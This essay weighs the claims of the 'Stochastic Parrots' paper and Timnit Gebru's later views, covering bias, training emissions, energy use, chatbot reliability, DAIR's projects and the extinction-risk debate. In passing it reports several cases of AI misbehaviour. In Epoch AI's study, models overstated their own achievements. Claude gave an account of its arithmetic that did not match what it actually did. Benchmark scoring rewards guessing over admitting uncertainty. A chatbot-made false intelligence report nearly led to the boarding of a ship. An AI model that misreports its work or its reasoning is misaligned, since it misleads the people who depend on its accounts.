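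The published version gives reasons to doubt that technical fixes for bias would suffice. Researchers often use one program to score how abusive another program's output is, but a widely used scorer rated sentences as more toxic simply because they mentioned a marginalized group. Auditors must also decide in advance which groups to check, and most had started from categories in American law, such as race and gender. These are good reasons to distrust a test that finds no bias, but they do not show that attempts to reduce bias fail. Such attempts may succeed only in part, since a model trained to avoid slurs may still call a woman's complaint about sexism a "tantrum", the paper's example of a prejudice that no list of forbidden words would catch.

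### The 284-tonne estimate

Dean's objection about energy is easier to check. The figure of 284 tonnes comes from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. It concerns a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs for a model and keeps the best. Google researchers had run such a search and reported that it took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues worked out the emissions from that number:

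1. A full-size model of this kind needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight graphics chips, so 979 million steps would take about 274,000 hours.
2. The machine drew about 1.5 kilowatts. Data centres used another 58% on top of that, mainly for cooling, which brings the total to about 656,000 kilowatt-hours.
3. At the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that makes 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

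The mistake is in the first step. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Google team had searched with a small stand-in task and scaled up only the winning designs. The search used 200 of Google's own chips for 6.8 days and emitted 3.2 tonnes, so the estimate was 88 times too high. It would have been 18.7 times too high even for an organization with average equipment, and Google's more efficient chips and data centre account for the rest.

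Bender and colleagues added a small error by writing that Strubell's team had trained the model, when the team had only extrapolated from someone else's report. MIT Technology Review told readers to treat Strubell's figures as minimums. Developers also run a neural architecture search once for a whole family of models, so its emissions are not those of training a typical model.

This only partly vindicates Dean. The correction appeared in April 2021, a month after the disputed paper was published and more than four months after Dean rejected it. He co-wrote the correction, as did David So, who had led the original search. Outsiders could not easily have found the error, because the search team's paper did not make it obvious that the search had used a small task. Patterson and colleagues concluded that developers should measure and publish their own energy use, which is close to what Bender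 and colleagues had recommended.

Dean had a better point about model size. Bender and colleagues wrote that environmental impact "scales with model size", but Patterson and colleagues' figures for individual training runs do not follow that pattern.

| Model | Parameters | Electricity for training | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShard (Google) | 619 billion | 24 MWh | 4.3 tonnes |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | 1.5 trillion | 179 MWh | 59 tonnes |
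| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 1,287 MWh | 552 tonnes |

The two Google models are "sparse", meaning they use only a small fraction of their parameters for each word. Switch Transformer had more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needed about a seventh of the electricity. Both sparse models appear in the disputed paper's list of large models. Bender and colleagues chose a bad example, but training GPT-3, one of the most prominent models of the day, emitted nearly twice as much as the discredited estimate.

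### Energy per query and in total

Models use energy when they run as well as when they are trained. Nvidia estimated in 2019 that running finished models made up 80 to 90% of machine-learning work, and Bender and colleagues acknowledged that this might use far more energy than training in the long run. Patterson and colleagues were optimistic about the total, writing that the long-feared explosion in data centres' energy use "has not materialized". They cited research that consumption had grown by only 6% since 2010 while computing capacity had grown by 550%.

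That optimism is now out of date. Data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a thousand times what it took to train GPT-3. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. World electricity demand grew by only 3%, to 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7% of it. The agency expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of world demand.

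The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently. A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than running a television for the time it takes to answer. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional web search in the world, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. Someone who asks a chatbot a few short questions a day hardly needs to worry about the electricity.

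Total consumption can still rise because people are giving AI more tasks and harder ones. Generating a video, or having an AI agent work through a long job, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Suppose that in one year people send only simple queries, each using one unit of electricity. A year later, every kind of task needs a tenth as much as before, so a simple query uses 0.1 units. But one task in a hundred is now an agent job that uses 1,000 times as much, or 100 units. The average task then uses 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1.1 units, and the whole efficiency gain has disappeared. If the number of users also triples, as the major providers reported over the past year, total consumption is 3.3 times what it was. These numbers are invented, apart from the growth in users, but they fit the ranges the IEA gives.

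The harm from the extra electricity depends on its source. Bender and colleagues argued that data centres take clean power away from other uses. Patterson and colleagues called that a fallacy, because a company that signs long-term contracts for wind and solar power pays for new plants. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* supports Patterson's side, reporting that technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. But developers who can't get a grid connection quickly are planning their own gas-fired plants, mostly in the United States. The IEA thinks these could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

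The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, roughly 2% of the emissions from electricity generation worldwide. It also estimates that AI could by then save energy equal to 3% of the world's final consumption if industry and other users adopted it widely. Those savings may not happen, whereas many of the data centres are already under construction. On these figures AI is a growing but still modest contributor to climate change, and Bender and colleagues went too far in saying that environmental impact should be the first consideration. Their question about who pays has become more pressing for people who live near new data centres, where a sudden large demand for power can raise electricity prices if the grid has little spare capacity.

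## The claim that chatbots repeat without understanding

The phrase "stochastic parrot" is now better known than the rest of the 2021 paper, which described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". The reasoning behind the phrase had already appeared in 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), where Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany, argued that no system can learn meaning from text alone. The dispute started with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018, according to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*.

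### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller call the observable part of language its form, such as marks on a page, sounds, or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker might intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Listeners do this partly from the conventional meaning of the words, which stays the same whoever is speaking, and partly from what they know about the speaker and the situation. If a friend advises against inviting "two China trips" to one party, the listener has to work out that a "China trip" is a person who has just been to China and will talk about it.

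A system that only predicts text is trained on expressions without the intentions behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn which expressions go with which intentions, however much text it processes. They compare this to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words.

Their main illustration is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is extremely good at spotting patterns and eventually predicts very accurately how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and begins answering in B's place.

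O manages small talk, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. To help, O would have to connect the words to real objects and reason about them. O cannot do this, so A would discover the deception.

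The catapult episode shows why fluent output is poor evidence of understanding. People who write English sentences usually mean something by them, so A assumes that O does too and supplies the meaning. O's reply makes sense to A even though O understood neither the question nor the answer.

The bear episode is a prediction, which makes the argument easier to test than some older ones. In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment (1980), a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any of it. Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so no performance could count against his argument. Bender and Koller, by contrast, say that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give usable advice on bears, perhaps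 only because the internet contains a lot of it, so the example no longer separates people from machines as it did in 2020.

### Understanding, reliability and ability

People who call a chatbot a stochastic parrot may mean that it doesn't understand language, that nobody should rely on what it says, or that it can't do difficult intellectual work. The original argument directly supports only the first claim.

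Understanding and reliability are separate even by Bender and Koller's own definitions. They warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, since speakers can lie or be mistaken. A witness can understand a question and still answer it wrongly, and a pocket calculator gets sums right without understanding them. The argument does give a reason for suspicion, because training to predict text rewards a model for likely continuations. When a likely continuation is false, nothing in that training corrects it, though how often this happens has to be measured.

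The argument has even less bearing on ability. Bender and Koller thought that apparent reasoning was sometimes "a mirage", and they had evidence. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when other researchers added negated versions of the questions, which removed the verbal clues to the right answers. But this finding was about BERT, and a later model could pass the harder test without affecting the argument about meaning.

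Both sides sometimes move quickly between these claims. In slides for a lecture at a children's hospital in Toronto, Bender (2023) went from saying that language models "only mimic language use, without understanding" to saying that there are "almost no appropriate use cases" for them. She gave other reasons in between, including bias and misleading fluency, and a hospital has reason to be stricter than most users. Still, a tool can be useful without understanding anything, so her conclusion depends on how often the models make errors and how serious those errors are. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, more carefully separates the complaint that models are unreliable and untruthful from the complaint that they are "shallow", and argues only against the second. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, blames the confusion on critics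 for never clearly defining "stochastic parrots". It considers the critique refuted on some readings and still valid on others.

### Whether later training makes a difference

Gebru still holds this view. In an October 2026 interview with The Paper, a Chinese news site, which Eastmoney republished as *“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), she said that developers have added many fancy things to raw models such as GPT-3 without changing the underlying mechanism. She said a chatbot's output may happen to be true, but nobody can expect it to be, because of how the underlying model works. She also complained that AI companies and their friends tell legislators to stop listening to people who talk about stochastic parrots, on the grounds that the models are now completely different.

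She is right about the mechanism in one sense, because today's chatbots still produce text piece by piece from probabilities, as GPT-3 did. But Bender and Koller's argument depends on what a model learned from, not on how it produces text, and the training material has changed. Developers now train chatbots on pictures as well as text, and on people's judgements of which answer best served the person who asked. Those judgements carry some information about intentions, which were missing from plain text.

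Programming is the clearest case. Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They argued that it could not learn what the programs mean, because its training data would not show what any program does when it runs. Developers now routinely train models by running the programs the models write and rewarding those that pass a set of tests. This training links code to its effects, so on Bender and Koller's own account of meaning for programs, it could teach a model something about what code means.

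Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's co-authors, distinguishes language models from the AI systems built around them in a blog post. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that Mitchell does not count the systems as stochastic parrots. She also defends the phrase as a way to stop people from treating machines as human. A chatbot that can search the web or run a calculation has access to something besides its training text, so Mitchell's distinction seems to describe current products better than Gebru's blanket statement.

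### The Chinese merchant ship

When The Paper asked Gebru whether the phrase "stochastic parrot" still applied, she said that two countries had recently almost gone to war because a chatbot made up a fact. She called this a perfect example.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, according to Feng's (2026) summary of CNN's report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst missed the error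 and used AI again to turn the answer into a formal report, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. That report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate.

They began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to the CNN extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding.

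CNN relied on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the boarding preparations. It did not specify what the ship was really carrying. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The basic account is plausible and detailed, but no official has confirmed it in any of these reports.

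Gebru's remark about war goes further than the evidence. One of the four sources said that the report "almost started a war", but CNN wrote more cautiously that an operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict". On the reported facts, the United States nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship on false grounds. The danger was serious, particularly with a war already under way nearby. But a war over the ship would also have required China to answer with force and both governments to escalate, and nothing in the reports suggests that China knew about the plan.

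The case also probably doesn't show a lack of understanding. Intelligence services made the same kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States wrongly claimed that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such cargo. The people who made that claim presumably understood what a chemical weapon was. A false statement about a cargo shows that its source, whether a person or a program, was unreliable on that occasion, but it shows little about why.

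The case fits the catapult episode well. The commanders, like A, received a message in a familiar form and assumed that someone had thought about its contents. The AI formatting made this worse because it removed the signs of carelessness that might have made a reader suspicious. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Feng that the remedy is the old practice of checking information against several sources. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI targeting mistakes.

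Gebru told Eastmoney's source that a company should be held responsible if it advertises its product misleadingly or pushes it into unsuitable uses, and so should anyone who prepares a major operation based on unverified output. She thinks such systems should not be used in military decisions without thorough testing. This seems sensible, and it doesn't depend on the parrot argument. Nobody can yet say whether a company was at fault here, because CNN could not establish whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system.

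### How often models state falsehoods

The ship example is a single case, and a general claim about reliability needs error rates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives a mathematical reason to expect errors from raw language models. It considers facts that a model can't work out from other facts because they follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. The researchers calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a raw model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no mistakes. This result, from a company Gebru distrusts, supports her point about the underlying mechanism.

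The same researchers argue that later training can reduce the problem, but often makes it worse. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will score higher than one that admits ignorance. OpenAI's own results on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions, show how large the effect is:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
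|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models got almost the same number of questions right, but one stated nearly three times as many falsehoods. That model would have scored higher on a test that counts only right answers.

Chatbots make fewer errors on ordinary questions than on SimpleQA, but still make many. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found major accuracy problems in 20%. The journalists judged consumer versions that the companies have since replaced, so the figure is a poor guide to the best current models.

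The Maritime Executive noted in its report on the ship that newer models are less likely to invent results but still make mistakes. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method of training AI. Neither matched a recent human method, and their write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Such exaggeration is harder to catch than a wrong birthday, because a reader may have to repeat the experiments to discover it.

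A chatbot's error rate depends on the question, the model and whether the model is allowed to decline to answer, so no single rate can settle whether chatbots are reliable. On this evidence, Gebru is right that nobody should treat a chatbot's unsupported statement as established fact, but she goes too far in treating all chatbots as equally untrustworthy because they share a mechanism.

### A proof that nobody had written

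The evidence on difficult intellectual work counts against this claim. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which computer scientists had based many other results. The conjecture concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions. Each condition names three statements, specifies true or false for each, and is met if at least one statement has its specified value. The task is to decide whether all the conditions can be met at once.

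With n statements there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, which is about a million for 20 statements and about a million million for 40. Cleverer methods were already known, but they all needed a time that grew roughly like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. The hypothesis said that no method could do fundamentally better. A method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n refutes it, though the method may not help solve puzzles of practical size.

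The result came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

This rules out the everyday reading of "parrot". A program that could only repeat its training text would have repeated the hypothesis, because many papers assumed it. It also refutes the claim that systems based on language models can't do hard intellectual work. Gebru told The Paper that she doesn't believe anything people from these companies say until they publish papers, data and code for others to examine. A Lean proof meets the most important part of that demand, since anyone can check it without trusting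 OpenAI. But the model and its training data remain secret, so outsiders can't trace how the model arrived at the idea.

Defenders of the parrot view can reply, with good reason, that formal mathematics is the one subject in which form is enough. Lean accepts a proof if each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, whatever the symbols stand for. An octopus with enough patience could in principle become a great mathematician without learning what a coconut is. Lean also supplies the reliability that the model lacks, because a system can make thousands of bad attempts and discard those that Lean rejects. The analyst who asked about the ship had no program that could reject a false answer about its cargo.

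OpenAI's other mathematical work that month supports the point about checking. It posted 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research. Only about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check. Three in 722 is a low rate, but the true error rate could be higher because readers may not have found errors in the others yet.

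The reply preserves the claim about meaning by narrowing it. If a system can find a new proof without understanding, a lack of understanding is no longer a reason to expect poor work where someone can check the results. That applies to much of mathematics and programming, but not to a ship's cargo.

### What researchers find inside the models

Critics of the parrot view also point to experiments that look for understanding inside the model, because fluent output can mislead. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, written as labels for squares. The model received no rules and no picture of a board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

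The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to determine from the numbers inside the model whether each square was empty or held a black or a white disc. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for a probe of an untrained model. The model might still have held this information without using it, so the researchers altered the internal numbers to flip a disc from one colour to the other. The model then began predicting moves that were legal on the altered board. It had learned from form alone to build something that worked like a board, and it used this to predict moves.

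Anthropic has found something similar to planning in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared inside the model before it wrote any of the second line, which then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". A model that chooses one word at a time can therefore still prepare for a word much later in the sentence. The researchers caution that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

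These experiments count heavily against the word "haphazardly". They count less against Bender and Koller, who accepted that models learn a good deal of linguistic structure. A sequence of Othello moves determines the position of every disc, so the board can be worked out from the text, but telegrams about coconuts don't determine what a coconut is in the same way. A defender of their view can also say that Claude's internal representation of "rabbit" is linked to other words and not to any animal. But people also learn about many things only from reading, and nobody concludes that a historian doesn't understand the word "Napoleon". The remaining disagreement is over how much contact with the world understanding requires, and experiments on a model's internal workings can't settle it alone.

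The same Anthropic study also contains a clear example of parroting. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the textbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That explanation came from what people write about arithmetic and did not match what the model had done.

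## DAIR and the smaller systems Gebru proposes

Gebru wants developers to fix existing AI and also to build different kinds, and the second half of her award citation is about the different kinds. The jury's phrase about technology rooted in "justice, lived experience and human agency" is close to the language of her institute, DAIR. According to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she founded it wanting researchers to work from "their communities and lived experiences", which means studying places and jobs they know first-hand. "Human agency" probably refers to her belief that people can choose which AI to build, or refuse to build it. In the same announcement, she complained that talk of superhuman AI made the technology seem "both inevitable and beyond our control". "Justice" is the vaguest of the three terms, but it fits DAIR's aim that the people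 who bear the harms of AI should share in its benefits.

### How the institute works

Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after Google ended her employment. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that DAIR started with $3.7 million as a project of the nonprofit Code for Science and Society and planned to become a separate nonprofit later. The launch announcement names the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as funders. The Rockefeller Foundation announced its own funding in *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR*.

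DAIR is small. Its website has profiles of 24 people, including students, professors at other institutions and two outside advisers. In *Second Year Anniversary*, a December 2023 post, Gebru wrote that the team came from 14 countries on three continents. Staff stay where they live, and many have other jobs. Krystal Kauffman, for example, leads Turkopticon, a group that campaigns for people who do small online tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Gebru wants to avoid "parachute science", in which researchers fly in, collect their data and leave. Local researchers know what to ask and whom, though they may find it harder to publish findings their neighbours or colleagues won't like.

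### Townships, data work and delivery vans

Under apartheid, South Africa's government forced black people to live in townships, separate from the white suburbs. Raesetje Sefala, DAIR's first research fellow, grew up in a township and uses satellite images to study how that segregation has changed. The research is titled *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid in South Africa*, according to Code for Science and Society. Images of the same land in different years show what people have built on it, and a computer can compare far more images than a person could. According to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021), the analysis suggested that in one densely populated poor region, most of the vacant land became housing for wealthy people between 2011 and 2017.

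That is useful evidence in debates about housing policy, although a satellite image can't show who owned the land or why officials let developers build there. The project also makes it hard to describe Gebru as an opponent of AI, because Sefala uses computer vision, the same branch of AI as the face-analysis products that Gebru audited in 2018.

DAIR's other projects rely more on testimony. Data workers label the text and images that developers use to train AI, and in the Data Workers' Inquiry they research their own workplaces. Since 2024, 35 of them from 13 countries have taken part, according to DCN's *Data Workers’ Inquiry receives Award of Distinction at Prix Ars Electronica 2026*. The jury for that prize, which is for work that combines art, technology and society, praised the project for moving "research agency toward data workers themselves". Workers may well tell a colleague things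 they wouldn't tell a visiting academic. But 35 participants cannot show how common any problem is, and an arts jury cannot check their findings.

In 2025 DAIR published *Driven Down*, a study of how Amazon monitors its delivery drivers. Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver, wrote it with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Sandra Barcenas. They interviewed drivers and concluded that Amazon uses surveillance to increase workloads and punish drivers inconsistently, and that the system exposes them to wage theft and unsafe conditions, according to the newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast Hanna presents with Emily Bender. Futurism's *Driven Nuts* describes a driver, "Johnny", who reported a hazard and was urged back into the path of a wildfire.

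Amazon has nearly 400,000 such drivers, according to Futurism. Interviews can show how monitoring affects drivers, but estimating how often they lose pay or face danger would require records from a much larger sample. The researchers changed the drivers' names to protect them from retaliation, which is reasonable but makes individual stories harder to verify.

### Building for one language at a time

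DAIR's work on language technology grew out of the war in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, which began in 2020. Gebru told Navaroli (2025) on the podcast series *Through to Thriving* that she saw hatred spreading on social media in Tigrinya, her first language, and tried to report it. By her account, the response amounted to saying that Tigrinya speakers brought in too little advertising money to justify the effort. Her team wanted to study the posts but first had to build tools that could process the language.

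Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a DAIR fellow, now develops open-source tools for analysing social media in Tigrinya, Tigre and Amharic. Such tools can show how much hateful material circulates and whether a platform removes it. Proving that a post led to an attack would need other evidence. Even the number of deaths in the war is uncertain. DAIR's anniversary post cited 700,000 to 800,000, while Gebru told Navaroli it was over a million.

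Hadgu also co-founded Lesan, a company that translates between Amharic, Tigrinya and English. It is Gebru's main example of an alternative to a single model for every task and language. She wants many organisations around the world to build "small, task specific models", each for people they know, and to keep the profits in those communities. Some people advised Hadgu to close Lesan because the big companies' general models had supposedly made it obsolete. Gebru says its translations are better than any large company's because Hadgu knows the context and cares about the people who use them. This is plausible, but she is not a neutral judge of a DAIR fellow's company, and the comparison goes out of date whenever a large company releases a new model.

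Starting with the users can also change what developers decide to build. In 2025 DAIR was working with Whose Knowledge?, an organisation that examines whose knowledge appears online. Wikipedia editors in some languages had told the researchers that they lacked spell checkers, keyboards and speech-to-text tools. The team first planned such tools, then wondered whether a written encyclopedia was the right form for an oral culture. It is now also considering archives that people could edit by speaking. Gebru's grandmother, for example, spoke only Tigrinya and could not read or write, so a spell checker would not have helped her.

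In 2026, Gebru gave Scientific American the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech and language tools on a small budget. Karen Hao described its methods for MIT Technology Review in *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). To train a program that turns spoken Māori into text, Te Hiku needed recordings matched with the words spoken. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings totaling 310 hours, or about seven minutes per person. Developers of English systems typically use thousands of hours.

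Te Hiku adapted an open-source speech model from the Mozilla Foundation, and the first version of its program was 86% accurate. If that figure counts words, the program got about one word in seven wrong, which is good enough for searching a radio archive but not for a court transcript. Te Hiku also bought an advanced AI computer at half price. It probably got the recordings mainly because its audience trusted it, and a foreign company could not have gained that trust in ten days, however much it paid.

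### Where small models win, and where they don't

A model built for one task is easier to test than a chatbot. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure error rates in 2018 because each product answered one question and every photograph had a correct label. Nobody can compile a comparable test of everything people might ask a chatbot. A translation program can also make dangerous mistakes, but an analyst wouldn't use it to assess a ship's cargo.

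A narrow task does not guarantee quality, however. The face-analysis products were narrow and still did badly on darker-skinned women. Amazon's monitoring tools also have a defined purpose, and the drivers object to that purpose. Gebru's proposal therefore depends more on its other condition, that developers should be close to users and answerable to them. A small model from a distant supplier would offer few of the benefits she describes.

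Gebru told Navaroli that the more languages a company covers, the less accurate it will be in each. This is true if the developers' time and the model's size are fixed. But languages share vocabulary and grammar, so a model can apply some of what it learns from one language to another. This helps most when a language has little text, provided the model has also learned from a related language. A larger model also has more room for each language. A general model may therefore outperform a specialist one in the languages Gebru is worried about. Finding out requires testing both on the same material, with speakers of the language as judges.

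General models have a clearer advantage when nobody can define the task in advance. Gebru told Scientific American that developers "cannot innovate" by pretending they have unlimited data and chips. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is strong evidence against her claim, since it came from companies that had spent heavily on both. It is hard to see how a community organisation could have commissioned a small model to find an idea no one had yet had. Someone who wants to translate a letter, check a contract and plan a journey may also prefer one adequate program to three excellent ones.

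Covering only a few languages is also a commercial problem. Gebru acknowledges that a customer who needs ten languages will choose a large company that offers all of them badly over a small one that offers two well. She proposes a federation of African language-technology companies, each working on a few languages. DAIR was helping to set it up in 2025. About a third of the world's 7,000 languages, or roughly 2,300, are spoken in Africa. If each member covered three, the federation would need nearly 800 members to cover them all. Many of these languages have too few speakers to support a business, so either the larger members or outside donors would have to pay for them. A company with a general model can add a small language much more cheaply, even if the result is poor.

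Gebru also argues that the speakers of a language should be the main people to profit from technology built on it, and she objects to multinational companies using their words without consent or payment. These arguments would still apply if a general model spoke perfect Tigrinya.

### Computing power and money

Te Hiku built its own cluster, a group of linked computers, instead of renting machines from Google or Amazon. Gebru found this inspiring, and it gives the broadcaster control over where its recordings are kept and who can use them. Te Hiku still has to buy chips from an industry dominated by a few companies. An organisation that builds on someone else's open model also inherits whatever the developer put into the training data, often with no datasheet to explain it. Even so, a model stored on an organisation's own computer is much harder to take away than a cloud service, whose owner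 can raise the price or close the account.

In a Guardian article quoted by Tech Brew, Gebru wrote that the technology leaders "who push out people like me" also control big philanthropy. She added that if she antagonised a funder, her colleagues could lose their jobs too. DAIR planned from the start to earn part of its income from consulting. Two years later it was still hoping to try new sources of income, and its website says it is working out whether it can provide services.

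Foundations remain important to DAIR. In 2025 one of its original funders gave it another $800,000 over 22 months, or about $436,000 a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. The grant is for general running costs, so DAIR can choose its own projects, which gives Gebru much more freedom than she had at Google. But a foundation that doesn't direct DAIR's work can still decline to renew its grant, and DAIR has yet to show that it could manage without foundation money.

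### Her objection to "slow down AI"

The Paper asked Gebru in October 2026 whether AI development should slow down. She questioned the phrase because it assumes that developers are going too fast along the only possible road. In her view, companies tell the public that huge models are inevitable, that they will bring utopia and that a rival will otherwise build them, which leaves people to choose only the speed. She would rather ask how many different kinds of technology could exist under the name "AI".

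She considers that name marketing too, and said that computer scientists invented it in 1956 to avoid the influence of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. John McCarthy, who coined the term, did later say that avoiding Wiener was one of his reasons. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, impressed her by getting more out of older hardware, but she thinks it still follows the mainstream approach because it trains large models on huge amounts of data.

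The objection works well against anyone who treats the current path as inevitable, but less well against people who want particular companies to delay particular models, since they can agree with everything Gebru says about alternatives. Even a hundred successful projects like Lesan would not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from training a larger model next year, and someone would still have to decide whether to let them. Gebru herself supports allowing enough time for thorough testing, which in practice would slow the large developers. She is mainly suspicious of who is calling for a slowdown, and when the companies that build these models do so, she wants to know whether they mean the same change she does.

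## The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Gebru's suspicion of calls for a slowdown goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, published its "pause" letter. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked AI laboratories to stop work for six months on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which annoyed people who had written that paper, including Margaret Mitchell. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Reuters quoted her as saying that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", and reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

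On 31 March Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply. DP Tribune reported that they agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Axbom (2023) quotes a passage linking FLI to a vision of people colonising space and creating trillions of digital minds. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms to "people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

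That May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it, though he had criticized the pause letter. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker said such talk distracts the public and regulators from concrete harms.

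Gebru made the case again in an interview with WIRED in September 2026. This time she cited autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, as a harm that people were avoiding discussing. She also compared AI to a bridge to argue that responsibility stays with people, according to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026). When a bridge collapses, investigators look for whoever designed it badly or skipped the inspection, and they don't attribute the collapse to the bridge's intentions.

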